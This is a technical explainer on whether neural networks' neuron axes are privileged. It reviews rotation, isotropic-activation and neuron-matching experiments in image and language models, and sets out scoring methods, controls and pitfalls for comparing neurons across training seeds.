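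A layer of two neurons shows why retraining can't repair the damage. Suppose two images produce (1, −5) and (3, −3) before the ReLU. The ReLU turns these into (1, 0) and (3, 0), so later layers can tell the images apart. If we first apply the 45-degree rotation from the earlier ReLU example, the values become (4.24, −2.83) and (4.24, 0), and the ReLU turns both into (4.24, 0). Later layers then receive the same input for both images, so no amount of retraining lets them tell the images apart. This happens because the rotation mixes the second neuron's negative value, which the ReLU would otherwise have discarded, into the first neuron's value.

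Brown and colleagues trained a Myrtle CNN to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, rotated the input to the first layer's activation function, froze that layer and retrained everything after it. They then did the same to the second layer, and so on through the network. For comparison, they trained networks whose first few layers kept their random initial weights. The error grew as they rotated more layers and was similar to the error of the networks with random layers, so the rotated layers were about as useful to the rest of the network as untrained layers. When they rotated and froze only one layer at a time, the error still rose significantly, especially for deeper layers.

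Rotating the first few layers did less damage than rotating the others, but this is weak evidence that their axes matter less. Earlier work had found that using random weights in the early layers of an image classifier reduced its accuracy only slightly. If random features are nearly good enough in a layer, this test can't detect much damage there, whatever the layer has learned.

Both experiments show that arbitrary axes are worse than the ones training found, but not that the trained axes are the only good ones. In the copying networks from the first section, for example, network A's neurons receive (3, −3, 4, −4) for the input (3, 4), and network B's receive (5, −5, 0, 0). A particular rotation of the four-neuron layer turns A's values into B's for every input, and a retrained output layer can still copy both numbers perfectly. The same is true for mixing $x_1$ and $x_2$ at any other angle,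 so A's layer has infinitely many equally good sets of axes.

But a random rotation of A's layer would almost certainly fail, because it would give the four neurons unrelated mixtures of $x_1$ and $x_2$, each switching on along a different line. The creases would no longer cancel in pairs, so no output layer could produce an exact copy. An experimenter who tried ten random rotations would see all ten fail and might conclude that A's axes were unique. The rotations of a layer with 64 channels form a 2,016-dimensional space, so random samples are very unlikely to include the good alternatives. Training from a new seed does find alternatives. Brown and colleagues found that their networks reached similar accuracy with neurons that corresponded poorly between runs, and they conclude that the axes matter but that no single set is necessary.

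The procedure is also harsher than necessary because it freezes the rotated layer's biases. As in the earlier example with two features, a suitable bias can prevent a ReLU from clipping rotated features. Some freezing is unavoidable, because a layer that could change all its weights would learn to undo the rotation. But retraining only the biases would help to separate the damage caused by the new axes from the damage caused by badly placed thresholds.

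### Moving the activation function's axes

Rotating a trained layer moves its features and leaves the activation function where it was. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, did the reverse, changing the axes on which the activation function acts before training and then checking where the activations went. For perpendicular unit vectors $b_1,\dots,b_n$, the altered function is

$$\sigma(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tanh(x\cdot b_i)\,b_i.$$

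The function $f(x)=\sum_i \tanh(x\cdot b_i)\,b_i$ applies tanh along orthonormal axes $b_i$. If these are the neuron axes, $f$ is the ordinary elementwise tanh, which squeezes every coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. If the axes are instead $b_1=(0.6, 0.8)$ and $b_2=(-0.8, 0.6)$, the input (3, 4) has components 5 and 0 along them, so $f$ returns almost exactly (0.6, 0.8). The ordinary tanh would return about (0.995, 0.999) for the same input.

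Bird trained small autoencoders on CIFAR photographs or MNIST handwritten digits. An autoencoder compresses its input into a narrow middle layer and then tries to reconstruct it. To avoid favouring particular axes through anything but the activation function, Bird used gradient descent with momentum and Gaussian initial weights, without normalisation or weight decay. In the main experiment, on MNIST, the middle layer had 24 neurons and no activation function before it. The tanh therefore could not directly squeeze the measured activations into a pattern, so any pattern had to come from the learned weights.

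The spotlight measure tests whether activation vectors point along a chosen set of axes. For each pair of axes $b_i$ and $b_j$, a unit vector $s(\theta)=b_i\cos\theta+b_j\sin\theta$ turns through a full circle in the plane that contains them. At each angle, Bird calculated the fraction of activation vectors $a$ that satisfy

$$\frac{a\cdot s(\theta)}{\lVert a\rVert}\ge\epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon=0.9$, this counts the vectors within about 26 degrees of the spotlight. The vector (5, 1) is 11 degrees from the first axis, so it counts when the spotlight points along that axis but not when it points halfway to the second, where (1, 1) counts instead. The fraction peaks every 90 degrees, when the spotlight reaches an axis, if activations gather around the axes, and at angles in between if they gather there.

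Before training, the fraction was close to zero at all angles, as expected for scattered vectors, because a 26-degree cone contains less than a billionth of all directions in 24 dimensions. After training, the fraction rose and fell as the spotlight turned, with peaks on the tanh's axes. It reached about 90% of the test images in some planes but stayed near zero in many others, so the activations had gathered around only some of the axes. A peak of 90% shows strong alignment, but it also means that the activations for most images point in nearly the same direction, whatever digit the images show, so that axis can distinguish them mainly by the size of the activation.

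As a control, Bird pointed the spotlight along three sets of axes in a network whose middle layer had 10 neurons. Random axes produced no signal, the neurons' own coordinates produced one small peak but no regular oscillation, and the tanh's axes produced a clear oscillation.

The activations' alignment with the tanh's new axes is not very surprising, because gradient descent is rotation-equivariant and the initial weights had no preferred direction. A network with a rotated tanh should therefore train like a rotated copy of an ordinary one, so if ordinary tanh networks align with their neurons, the altered networks must align with the new axes. The more informative result is that training produced any alignment when only the activation function could have caused it. With Adam, the optimizer would still have singled out the original coordinates, and both sets of axes might have influenced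 the alignment.

Bird also tried activation functions whose directions were not perpendicular. With these functions, the outcome depended on the number of directions and the size of the network.

| Directions on which the activation function acts, in a layer of $n$ neurons | Where the activations gathered |
|---|---|
| $n$ perpendicular axes, each in both directions | around the axes, though some large networks also had activations between them |
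| $n+1$ evenly spread directions | away from the directions in small networks, around them in large ones |
| $4n$ evenly spread directions | around the directions in some networks, away from them in others |

Even with perpendicular axes, a few networks gave no signal until Bird widened the cone to about 45 degrees, so their alignment was loose. Bird suggests that activations sometimes gather between the axes because there is more room there. A layer of 10 neurons has 20 directions along its axes, counting both signs, but 1,024 diagonal directions in which all neurons are equally active. The diagonals are closer together, so using them causes more interference. Bird acknowledges that this explanation does little to account for the results with $4n$ directions. Still, the exceptions show that an activation function can shape a representation without putting features on single axes. Similarly,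 Adam can depend on the axes and still push weights to a point halfway between them.

Bird examined individual axes class by class to look for recognisable content. One axis in a CIFAR network separated ships and aeroplanes from frogs, horses and deer, possibly by whether the picture contained sea or sky. Another seemed to separate vehicles from pets. This evidence is only suggestive, because Bird picked the examples by hand and inferred their meanings from the ten class labels, and some other neurons showed no such pattern.

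### Removing the preferred axes

The spotlight experiments included no activation function without preferred directions. Bird's follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, adds that comparison by replacing the elementwise tanh with an isotropic one, a radial activation of the kind described earlier:

$$f(x)=\tanh(\lVert x\rVert)\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

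The elementwise and isotropic tanh give the same output for any input on a neuron axis. For other inputs, the elementwise tanh usually changes the vector's direction, while the isotropic tanh changes only its length. For example, the elementwise tanh maps (2, 1), which is 27 degrees from the first axis, to (0.96, 0.76), which is at 38 degrees. The isotropic tanh maps it to (0.87, 0.44), still at 27 degrees.

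Bird again trained autoencoders in which nothing else favoured particular axes. A classifier would have been less suitable because it usually has one output neuron per class, which singles out axes in the output layer. Bird took the activations that lay close to a plane through two axes, projected them onto that plane and plotted their density. Unlike the spotlight measure, this keeps information about each vector's length.

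With the elementwise function, the activations tended to form narrow clusters in a pattern that matched the symmetry of the axes, while with the isotropic function they tended to stay smoothly spread out. The data can still cause isotropic networks to form clusters, so clusters alone don't show that the activation function is responsible; the evidence for that is their recurring arrangement around the axes.

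The two tanh networks differ in the range of their activations as well as in their symmetry. Isotropic tanh confines activations to a ball of radius 1, whereas elementwise tanh confines them to a cube whose corners, in a layer of 24 neurons, are 4.9 from the centre. Bird repeated the comparison with variants of leaky ReLU, which has no upper limit, and again found that the function's symmetry predicted the pattern. This makes it less likely that the limits of tanh caused the clusters.

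*Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, also by Bird, works out what happens to the idea of a neuron in such a network. Let $R\Lambda Q^{\top}$ be the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix $W_2$, with $\Lambda$ diagonal. Since an isotropic function $f$ gives the same result whether one rotates before or after it,

$$W_3\,f\big(W_2\,f(W_1x)\big)=(W_3R)\,f\big(\Lambda\,f(Q^{\top}W_1x)\big).$$

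The bracketed products are new weight matrices for the first and last layers. In the middle, each neuron now connects to only one neuron in the next layer, but the network still computes the same function. With ReLU, the weights generally can't be replaced this way without changing the function.

Bird tested this on a 100-by-100 layer in classifiers for Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories. Over 20 repeats, switching to the diagonal form changed the outputs by less than 0.001% on average, about as much as rounding error. Removing the 50 neurons with the smallest singular values, without retraining, changed the outputs by about 4% and lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points from a baseline of roughly 20%. One can rank and remove units in these networks, but the units come from a decomposition that the analyst chose after training.

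The available evidence doesn't establish that a network performs worse without preferred axes, even though elementwise thresholds can remove noise from features that lie on single neurons. Preliminary results from small autoencoders in *Emergence of Quantised Representations* suggest the opposite, since more tightly clustered representations had higher reconstruction error. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show what caused the extra error.

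*Isotropic Activation Functions* doesn't settle the question either, because it tests whether changing a network's structure preserves its function, not whether isotropic networks are competitive with conventional ones. The paper uses isotropic tanh as an untuned placeholder and notes that there is no general proof that such networks can approximate any function. Under identical training on CIFAR-10, the singular values also developed very differently in the isotropic and elementwise networks. A difference in accuracy could therefore reflect how well each activation function suits the usual training methods, which researchers developed for elementwise functions, as well as whether it has preferred axes.

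### Scoring recognisable features under rotation

The experiments above measure accuracy or the arrangement of activations. A more direct test of the content claim is to rotate a layer's activations and compare how recognisable the old and new coordinates are. This changes the analyst's axes but not the network.

In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated individual neurons with those that most strongly activated random directions, and found that the random directions seemed just as meaningful. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using network dissection, which measures how well the image regions where a neuron is most active overlap with regions people have labelled with a concept, such as "sky" or "dog". A neuron counts as interpretable if it matches a concept closely enough. Bau's group applied increasingly large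 rotations to a layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and found fewer interpretable coordinates the further they moved from the neuron axes. The two results may be compatible, since people can find a common theme in almost any small set of pictures, while network dissection requires a match with a fixed list of concepts.

Godfrey and colleagues repeated the 2017 experiment to see whether the neurons' advantage depends on an activation function. They drew a random rotation $Q$ and applied partial versions $Q^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha=0$ leaves the activations unchanged and $\alpha=1$ gives the full rotation. In two dimensions, if $Q$ rotated by 60 degrees, $Q^{0.5}$ would rotate by 30. They measured the outputs of residual blocks in three networks trained on ImageNet.

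| Network | Activation function on the measured output | Interpretable coordinates as the rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | fewer |
| ResNet-50, modified | none | about the same number |
| ConvNeXt, similar in size to ResNet-50 | none | more |

The modified ResNet-50 is the clearest evidence because it was designed to differ from the original only in lacking the ReLU on the block outputs, while the ConvNeXt differs in many other ways. The results from the three networks support Godfrey and colleagues' conclusion that studying individual neurons is justified for layers with certain activation functions, but not for every layer.

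The result has two weaknesses. First, the networks without the final ReLU had far fewer interpretable coordinates under any rotation, so rotating the modified ResNet-50 could lower its count by less. The ConvNeXt's increase shows that a low count can still change, though. Second, a ReLU sets many values to zero, which gives each channel sharply bounded active regions, and a rotation blurs them by mixing channels. Network dissection might give higher scores to channels with such boundaries even if training had not placed any concept on a particular channel. Scoring the ordinary ResNet-50 just before its final ReLU would help separate the effect of clipping from that of training, because it would remove the clipping but keep the learned weights.

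De Varda and colleagues applied a similar test to the residual streams of 12 language models. For each linguistic feature, they found the coordinate that correlated with it most strongly on one set of examples, then measured the correlation on held-out examples. They did this with the neuron axes and with random rotations, averaging over layers. They left out the first token, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special token, because very large activations there had inflated the results.

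| Feature | Average advantage of the neuron axes, in correlation | Models with an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct categories, such as caterpillars being insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Ratings of how strongly a word evokes each sense | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Ratings of a word's emotional qualities | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

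The advantage is small but appears for every type of feature. De Varda and colleagues also trained a linear readout to predict each feature from all the coordinates. In every model, the readout's weights were concentrated on fewer coordinates when the axes were the neurons than when they were randomly rotated. A feature was thus rarely confined to one neuron, but it was spread less evenly across neurons than it would be if the axes were arbitrary.

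They then searched for the rotation that gave the highest correlations, and it beat the neuron axes in all 12 models on every type of feature. A single rotation learned for all the features together did as well as a separate one for each, so the better axes can exist for all these features at once. But this is a weak test, because there were only 23 features, counting each grammatical test and each rating separately, and even the smallest models have 768 coordinates. If the features' directions are roughly perpendicular, one rotation can give each its own axis and leave hundreds unused. The neurons therefore fall well short of having one recognisable feature each, but the test doesn't show that any rotation could achieve this for everything the model represents.

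These results may be compatible with Godfrey and colleagues' finding that neurons have no advantage without an activation function, even though no elementwise function acts on the residual stream. The measures differ in sensitivity, and an average correlation can reveal a difference of 0.02 that might not change a count of neurons that pass a threshold. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may be one source of the advantage, and that a stream coordinate could also take on the preferences of a few MLP neurons if these supply most of its input. Neither explanation requires an activation function on the stream itself, and their experiments do not distinguish between them.

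### Training networks to match or avoid another network's axes

A network might align with its neuron axes as a side effect of training, without benefiting from it. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether alignment with particular axes improves performance. They trained new networks to classify CIFAR-10 images while also rewarding or penalising similarity to the axes of a reference network.

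They measured similarity with a score that Khosla and Williams introduced in *Soft Matching Distance* (2023). It pairs neurons in one layer with similar neurons in another, and can split a neuron between several partners if the layers differ in size. Unlike CKA, the score depends on a layer's axes, so rotating the layer can raise or lower it.

Srivastava and colleagues trained 180 networks for 20 epochs each, 100 based on AlexNet and 80 on the Myrtle CNN, with the extra objective applied at one layer of each network. At every layer they tested, the networks that maximised similarity to the reference classified images significantly more accurately than those that minimised it ($p<10^{-4}$, with 18 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to 20 networks per comparison). The gap was larger in deeper layers, where Brown and colleagues' rotations also did more damage. Srivastava and colleagues interpret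 the result as support for the idea that privileged axes help networks with nonlinear activation functions perform their task. Their conference abstract gives significance levels but not accuracies, so the practical size of the gap is unknown.

The main difficulty is that a network can lower its matching score without rotating anything. Suppose the reference layer has two uncorrelated neurons that vary equally. If a new layer has the same activations rotated by 45 degrees, each of its neurons has a correlation of about 0.71 with its best match, whereas the correlation is 0 if the layer responds to something unrelated. The penalty therefore rewards discarding useful information, which would reduce accuracy whatever axes the network used. In wider layers, a rotation can lower the score much further, but the network can still lower it by discarding information.

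Srivastava and colleagues say the score is sensitive to both individual neurons and whole populations of them, but they don't report a separate check that the two groups of networks kept the same geometry. Without one, we can't tell how much of the accuracy gap came from the axes. CKA could provide this check. If both groups had equally high CKA with the reference, the networks that avoided its axes would have kept its geometry, and the difference in accuracy would be much stronger evidence that the axes matter.

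The accuracy gap could also arise because matching the reference helped, rather than because avoiding it hurt. A trained network's activations contain information about how to classify the images, so imitating them could speed up learning, particularly in a run of only 20 epochs. A group trained without the extra objective would distinguish these explanations. Training one group to match the reference and another to match a randomly rotated copy of it would be an even better test. Both targets would have the same geometry and contain the same information, so a difference in accuracy would have to come from the axes. If the researchers took the targets before the ReLU, where values can be negative, each group's layer could produce its target.

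## How to compare neurons across seeds: scores and controls

A matching score can serve as a training objective, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment with a reference network, but its usual purpose is to test the convergence claim, that the same neurons recur in independently trained networks. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train two networks with the same architecture and data from different seeds.
2. Run both on the same inputs and record the activations of the same layer.
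3. Divide the inputs into a matching set and a test set.
4. On the matching set, pair each neuron with a counterpart in the other network.
5. On the test set, calculate the correlation within each pair and average over the pairs.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 after randomly rotating one network's activations.

The networks need different initial weights, because neurons that start out identical may still resemble each other after training, even if the order of the data differs. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, treat a new seed as the smallest change one can make to a training run. The similarity between seeds then gives a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect when the architecture or the data also differ.

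### Three ways to pair neurons

Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of the two layers, with one row per input and one column per neuron. If we centre each column on zero and scale it to length 1, the dot product $c_{ij}=x_i^{\top}y_j$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ of the first network and neuron $j$ of the second. Correlation ignores the scale of a neuron's activations, which suits ReLU layers, where reordering and positive rescaling are the only changes to the neurons that leave the network's function the same. Gated neurons and residual-stream coordinates can also change sign without affecting the function, so the absolute correlation suits them better.

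In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) also tried mutual information, which can detect relationships that correlation misses. In the first layer of their image classifiers, seven of the eight best-matched pairs were the same under both measures.

One-to-one matching, also called permutation matching, gives every neuron exactly one partner. For two layers of $n$ neurons, the score is

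$$s_{\text{one}}=\max_{\pi}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_{i\,\pi(i)},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all reorderings. There are $n!$ of these, but standard algorithms find the best one without trying them all.

Best-match scoring, which graph theorists call semi-matching, gives each neuron in $Y$ its most correlated neuron in $X$, even if another neuron has already taken it:

$$s_{\text{best}}=\frac1{n_y}\sum_{j=1}^{n_y}\max_i\ c_{ij}.$$

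Suppose two layers of two neurons have these correlations:

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| $x_2$ | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Best-match scoring pairs both $y_1$ and $y_2$ with $x_1$, for an average of 0.85. One-to-one matching must also use $x_2$. The best assignment pairs $x_1$ with $y_2$ and $x_2$ with $y_1$, for an average of 0.75. Taking the strongest pair first, $x_1$ and $y_1$, would leave $x_2$ with $y_2$ and give an average of only 0.5.

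Li and colleagues suggest that such conflicts could arise in real networks when, for example, one network uses six neurons to represent faces and another uses five. One-to-one matching must then pair the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron. Best-match scoring avoids this problem, but it favours wide layers because they offer more candidates. Suppose layers A and B each have two neurons, all four uncorrelated with one another, and layer C has a copy of each. Every neuron in A and B has a perfect match in C, so matching either layer to C gives a score of 1, although A and B have nothing in common. Matching C to A gives a score of 0.5, because only half of C's neurons have a match in A.

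Soft matching handles unequal widths symmetrically. It spreads a total weight of 1 equally over the neurons of each layer and lets a neuron divide its share among several partners:

$$s_{\text{soft}}=\max_{P\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,c_{ij},\qquad \sum_jP_{ij}=\frac1{n_x},\quad \sum_iP_{ij}=\frac1{n_y}.$$

In the comparison of A with C, each of A's neurons has a weight of 1/2, but its copy in C can take only 1/4. The other 1/4 must go to unrelated neurons, so the score is 0.5 in both directions. For layers of equal width, *Soft Matching Distance* shows that the best solution is a one-to-one matching.

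Some methods pair neurons by their weights instead of their activations. *Task-dependent clustering in permutation-aligned neural network weights* compared two such methods, which gave the same match for only 16.5% of hidden neurons on average. We should therefore be cautious about equating neuron 17 in one network with neuron 803 in another, even when the layers as a whole match well.

### Permutations, rotations and linear maps

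The scores above compare single neurons with single neurons, while more permissive measures allow a neuron to correspond to a mixture of neurons. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compares three measures for layers of equal width, each based on finding the matrix $M$ that minimises $\lVert XM-Y\rVert_F$.

| Measure | Permitted $M$ | What a perfect fit means |
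|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | permutations | the layers have the same neurons, up to reordering |
| Procrustes | orthogonal matrices | the activations have the same geometry |
| Linear regression | any matrix | a linear map can predict $Y$ from $X$ |

Every permutation matrix is orthogonal, and every orthogonal matrix is a linear map, so the fit to a given set of inputs can't get worse from one row to the next, though the fit to new inputs can. For example, with 768 neurons and 600 inputs, linear regression can usually fit any target perfectly on those inputs, even if the layers are unrelated.

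Best-match scoring uses a linear map whose matrix has one nonzero entry per column. The map isn't orthogonal if it uses a neuron twice, so the score doesn't fit neatly between these measures. Li and colleagues also used regression with a penalty on the weights, which tests whether a few neurons in one network can predict a neuron in the other.

Procrustes and linear regression, like CKA, can't test whether neuron axes matter, because the fitted matrix can undo any rotation of $X$. Only the neuron-matching scores can change when $X$ is rotated.

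### Four reference points

A raw matching score is hard to interpret because it depends on much more than whether neurons recur. Four other scores help separate the factors that affect it.

The first comparison is with untrained networks. Their neurons can be correlated before any learning because both networks receive the same inputs and have the same architecture. Subtracting the untrained score isolates the effect of training, but it doesn't show how much of that effect is specific to the axes, since training can also make the geometry of the two networks more similar. It is better to measure the effect of rotation both before and after training, as de Varda and colleagues did.

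To isolate the effect of the neuron axes, we randomly rotate one network's activations. We can draw the rotation $Q$ uniformly by applying a QR decomposition to a matrix of Gaussian numbers, and then match $XQ$ with $Y$. One rotation might match unusually well or badly by chance, so de Varda and colleagues average over ten.

The difference $s(X,Y)-s(XQ,Y)$ tests for a privileged basis. If the axes were arbitrary, training would be as likely to produce the activations $XQ$ as $X$, so the two scores would have the same distribution and their difference would average zero over many pairs of networks, however high the scores were. Width, the choice of inputs and shared geometry affect both scores, so they cannot produce a nonzero average difference if the axes are arbitrary.

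Gurnee and colleagues calculate this difference for each neuron separately. Their excess correlation for neuron $i$, averaged over $K$ other networks, is

$$\varrho_i=\frac1K\sum_{m=1}^{K}\Big(\max_j\rho^{(m)}_{ij}-\max_j\bar\rho^{(m)}_{ij}\Big),$$

where $\rho^{(m)}_{ij}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of network $m$ and $\bar\rho^{(m)}_{ij}$ is the correlation with coordinate $j$ after rotation. This can identify a few recurring neurons in a layer where most don't recur, and *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) uses it to follow individual neurons through training. Both studies multiply the activations by a Gaussian matrix instead of an exact rotation. This makes little difference to best-match scoring, because each new coordinate is still a random direction, but a Gaussian matrix doesn't preserve the geometry of the whole layer.

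*Soft Matching Distance* describes a more gradual version that uses the partial rotations $Q^{\alpha}$ from the network dissection experiments. If the neuron axes match better than nearby directions, the score should fall as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1.

In their test of linguistic features, de Varda and colleagues estimate a ceiling, the highest score that any rotation of the axes could reach. They learn a rotation by gradient descent, starting from the neuron axes, and score it on held-out inputs. Comparing this ceiling with the native score (the score in the neuron axes) shows how much better the match could be with other axes. The estimate is probably too low, because gradient descent can stop at a local optimum and the rotation can overfit. A rotation of 768 coordinates has 294,528 degrees of freedom, and the comparisons between language models used only about 376 sentences for training.

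The last reference point is a rotation-invariant score, such as CKA, representational similarity analysis or Procrustes, which measures whether the networks share a geometry. Without it, we can't tell whether the networks share a geometry but have arbitrary axes, or have unrelated representations, because the native and rotated scores are similar in both cases.

| Pattern | Interpretation |
|---|---|
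| Native score close to random, rotation-invariant score low | the networks represent the inputs differently, so the test reveals little about axes |
| Native score close to random, rotation-invariant score high | the networks share a geometry but not its axes |
| Native score between random and best rotation | the axes recur in part |
| Native score close to best rotation, both far above random | the axes recur about as closely as the geometry allows |

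### What rotation does to a perfect match

In the earlier example of two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, a 45-degree rotation lowered each neuron's best correlation from 1 to $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. If we ignore signs, no rotation can lower it further, and the average best correlation over all angles is 0.90. In such a small layer, a random rotation therefore lowers a perfect correlation by only 0.10 on average.

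With 768 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, a random direction's correlation with each neuron is approximately Gaussian, with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{768}\approx0.036$. The largest of 768 such correlations is typically about 3.4 standard deviations from zero, so the best match is about 0.12. For identical networks, rotation now lowers the score by 0.88. So the same degree of convergence can produce very different gaps in layers of different widths. One way to adjust for this is to divide the gap between the native and random scores by the gap between the best-rotation and random scores.

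Real neurons are usually correlated, and a few dominant directions can raise the random score far above 0.12. Suppose half of the total variance in each 768-neuron layer lies along one direction, which carries the same signal, such as sentence length, in both networks. This direction is randomly oriented relative to the neuron axes, and everything else in the two layers is unrelated. A few neurons in the first network will be almost pure copies of the signal, so they are the best match for nearly every neuron in the second. The average best-match score is then about 0.50. This is not evidence that many neurons recur, because a random rotation also gives about 0.50. The rotation spreads the signal just as randomly over the new axes, so the difference between the two scores is correctly zero.

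The difference can still mislead if the shared signal isn't spread randomly. Suppose each neuron in both networks is an equal mixture of the shared signal and a signal of its own. Every neuron in one network then correlates at 0.5 with every neuron in the other, so no pairing is better than another. But rotation still changes the score, by an amount that depends on the matching method.

| Method, with 768 neurons | Native score | Random rotation | Difference |
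|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, with signs | 0.50 | about 0 | +0.50 |
| One-to-one, absolute values | 0.50 | 0.37 | +0.13 |
| Best match, absolute values | 0.50 | 0.68 | −0.18 |

After the rotation, some coordinates contain much more of the shared signal than others, and about half contain it with a negative sign. One-to-one matching has to use every coordinate, so the positive and negative correlations cancel unless we take absolute values. Best-match scoring can reuse the coordinates that contain the most shared signal.

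In a ReLU layer where most neurons respond more strongly to high-contrast images, neurons from two networks could correlate because of that shared response. A simple check is to pair the neurons at random. If the matched pairs and the random pairs both have an average correlation of 0.50, the matching has found no individual counterparts. We can also remove the shared signal from both networks and repeat the test.

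De Varda and colleagues had a related problem when they compared language models with brain recordings. In the late layers of GPT-2 XL, every neuron coordinate contained a shared direction with the same sign. Matching by signed correlation put the neuron axes at a disadvantage, because only the rotated coordinates could match brain responses of either sign, so they matched by absolute correlation instead.

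### Where the test goes wrong

Choosing the pairs and scoring them on the same inputs rewards coincidences. With 100 inputs, two unrelated neurons have a correlation of about 0.1 in either direction by chance, and the best of 768 candidates reaches about 0.33. On new inputs, the expected correlation of the chosen pair is zero. The remedy is to choose each partner on the matching set and keep that choice, including its sign, for the test set:

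$$i(j)=\arg\max_i\big|c^{\text{match}}_{ij}\big|,\qquad s=\frac1{n_y}\sum_j\operatorname{sign}\!\big(c^{\text{match}}_{i(j)\,j}\big)\;c^{\text{test}}_{i(j)\,j}.$$

Closely related inputs must stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise the test set would contain near copies of the inputs used for matching. De Varda and colleagues, for example, kept both sentences of a minimal pair together.

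Dead neurons, which give the same output for every input, have no variance, so their correlations are undefined. Counting these correlations as zero gives a lower native score than leaving them out. Rotation mixes live neurons into every coordinate, so no rotated coordinate is dead, and the native and rotated scores would be averages over different numbers of usable coordinates. Removing dead neurons before the rotation avoids this mismatch, and the number removed is worth reporting. Neurons that are active on only a few inputs can cause the same problem, because they may be constant on the test set.

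A single token with extreme activations can give two unrelated neurons a high correlation. Suppose two neurons vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 on 999 tokens, but both reach 100 on the first token of the text. Their correlation is about 0.91 over all 1,000 tokens and about 0 without the first. A held-out test set doesn't help if it contains first tokens too. De Varda and colleagues excluded such tokens from their comparisons for this reason, as they did when testing linguistic features.

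High-variance neurons can distort both the scores and the random rotations used as controls. A score based on total squared error mostly measures how well the largest neurons match, so Li and colleagues scaled all channels to equal variance before fitting their regressions. Averaging one correlation per neuron also fixes the score, but not the rotation. If one of 768 neurons has a standard deviation 100 times larger than the others, it supplies about 93% of the total variance, and most coordinates of a randomly rotated layer are mainly copies of it. Scaling the neurons to equal variance before rotating prevents this, but the rotation then preserves the geometry of the rescaled activations, not the original ones. Kapoor and colleagues also recalculated their scores with rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, and got nearly identical results.

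In convolutional networks, each channel produces a map of activations for each image. Fitting a mapping between complete layers would take a lot of computation, so Kapoor and colleagues keep only the centre pixel of each channel. If two networks have the same edge detector but one responds a pixel further to the left, this method can underestimate the match, as they acknowledge. They repeated the analysis with randomly chosen pixels and found almost the same scores, which suggests that the centre isn't unusual. But each comparison still used a single position per channel, so the check doesn't rule out errors from small shifts between networks.

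Li and colleagues instead treat every position in every image as a separate observation of the channel. This uses more of the data but still doesn't correct for shifts. With either method, a rotation should mix only the channels. Rotating channels and positions together would also scramble the layout of the image, which could lower the score on its own.

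## Results of neuron matching in image and language models

Researchers have matched neurons between image classifiers, between language models, and between models and brains. The results for image classifiers conflict, and the evidence against convergence comes mainly from an experiment on network width.

### Wider networks match no better

In theory, two training runs should produce the same neurons if their layers are wide enough, because an infinitely wide layer starts with every possible random neuron in fixed proportions, whatever the seed. Brown and colleagues tested whether practical widths come close to this limit. They trained pairs of ResNet-20s, which are small residual networks, on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, at up to 32 times the normal width. In each layer, they matched neurons one-to-one between the two networks and measured the correlation within each pair. The average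 over all layers, which they call permutation correlation, stayed nearly constant as the networks widened and did not approach 1.

Earlier studies seemed to suggest that wide networks learn the same neurons in a different order. Averaging the weights of two trained networks usually produces a network that classifies images much worse than either original. Researchers call the extra error along the straight line between the two sets of weights a barrier. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's lowers the barrier, and for wide networks trained on CIFAR-10 it falls below 2%.

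Brown and colleagues found that much of the effect occurs because wide networks better tolerate disturbances to their weights. The barrier also shrank with width when they left the neurons in their original order. Averaging a trained network with an untrained one whose weights had the same overall size also lost less accuracy as width increased. An untrained network has no learned neurons to share, so shared neurons cannot explain this second result. A low barrier is therefore weak evidence that neurons recur across training runs.

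Brown and colleagues also compared pairs of trained networks with pairs that had random initial weights. The untrained pairs had the higher permutation correlation at all but the narrowest widths. By this measure, training makes the neurons of two networks less alike, which they regard as evidence against convergence. But the comparison involves no rotation, so it doesn't test whether the trained neurons match each other better than arbitrary axes would.

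Neurons matched better when two networks shared their first layers. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second, froze them, and trained the rest from new random weights. Sharing two blocks was enough to raise the permutation correlation significantly, both in ConvNeXts trained on CIFAR-10 and in Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet. In the ConvNeXts, sharing blocks also reduced the error from connecting the early layers of one network directly to the later layers of the other.

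Part of the rise in correlation is automatic, because residual connections carry the output of the shared blocks forward unchanged. If this output supplies half the variance of each later coordinate, and the rest comes from blocks that have learned nothing in common, each coordinate will still have a correlation of 0.5 with its counterpart. The direct connection is better evidence, because the later layers have to be able to use the activations they receive.

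### Stitching one network to another

Matching scores count every difference between two neurons, including differences that have no effect on later layers. Stitching measures only the differences that affect performance. One takes the early layers of network $f$ and the later layers of network $g$, freezes both, and trains a small layer to connect them. The stitching penalty is the accuracy lost:

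$$\frac{\mathrm{Acc}(f)+\mathrm{Acc}(g)}{2}-\mathrm{Acc}(\text{stitched network}).$$

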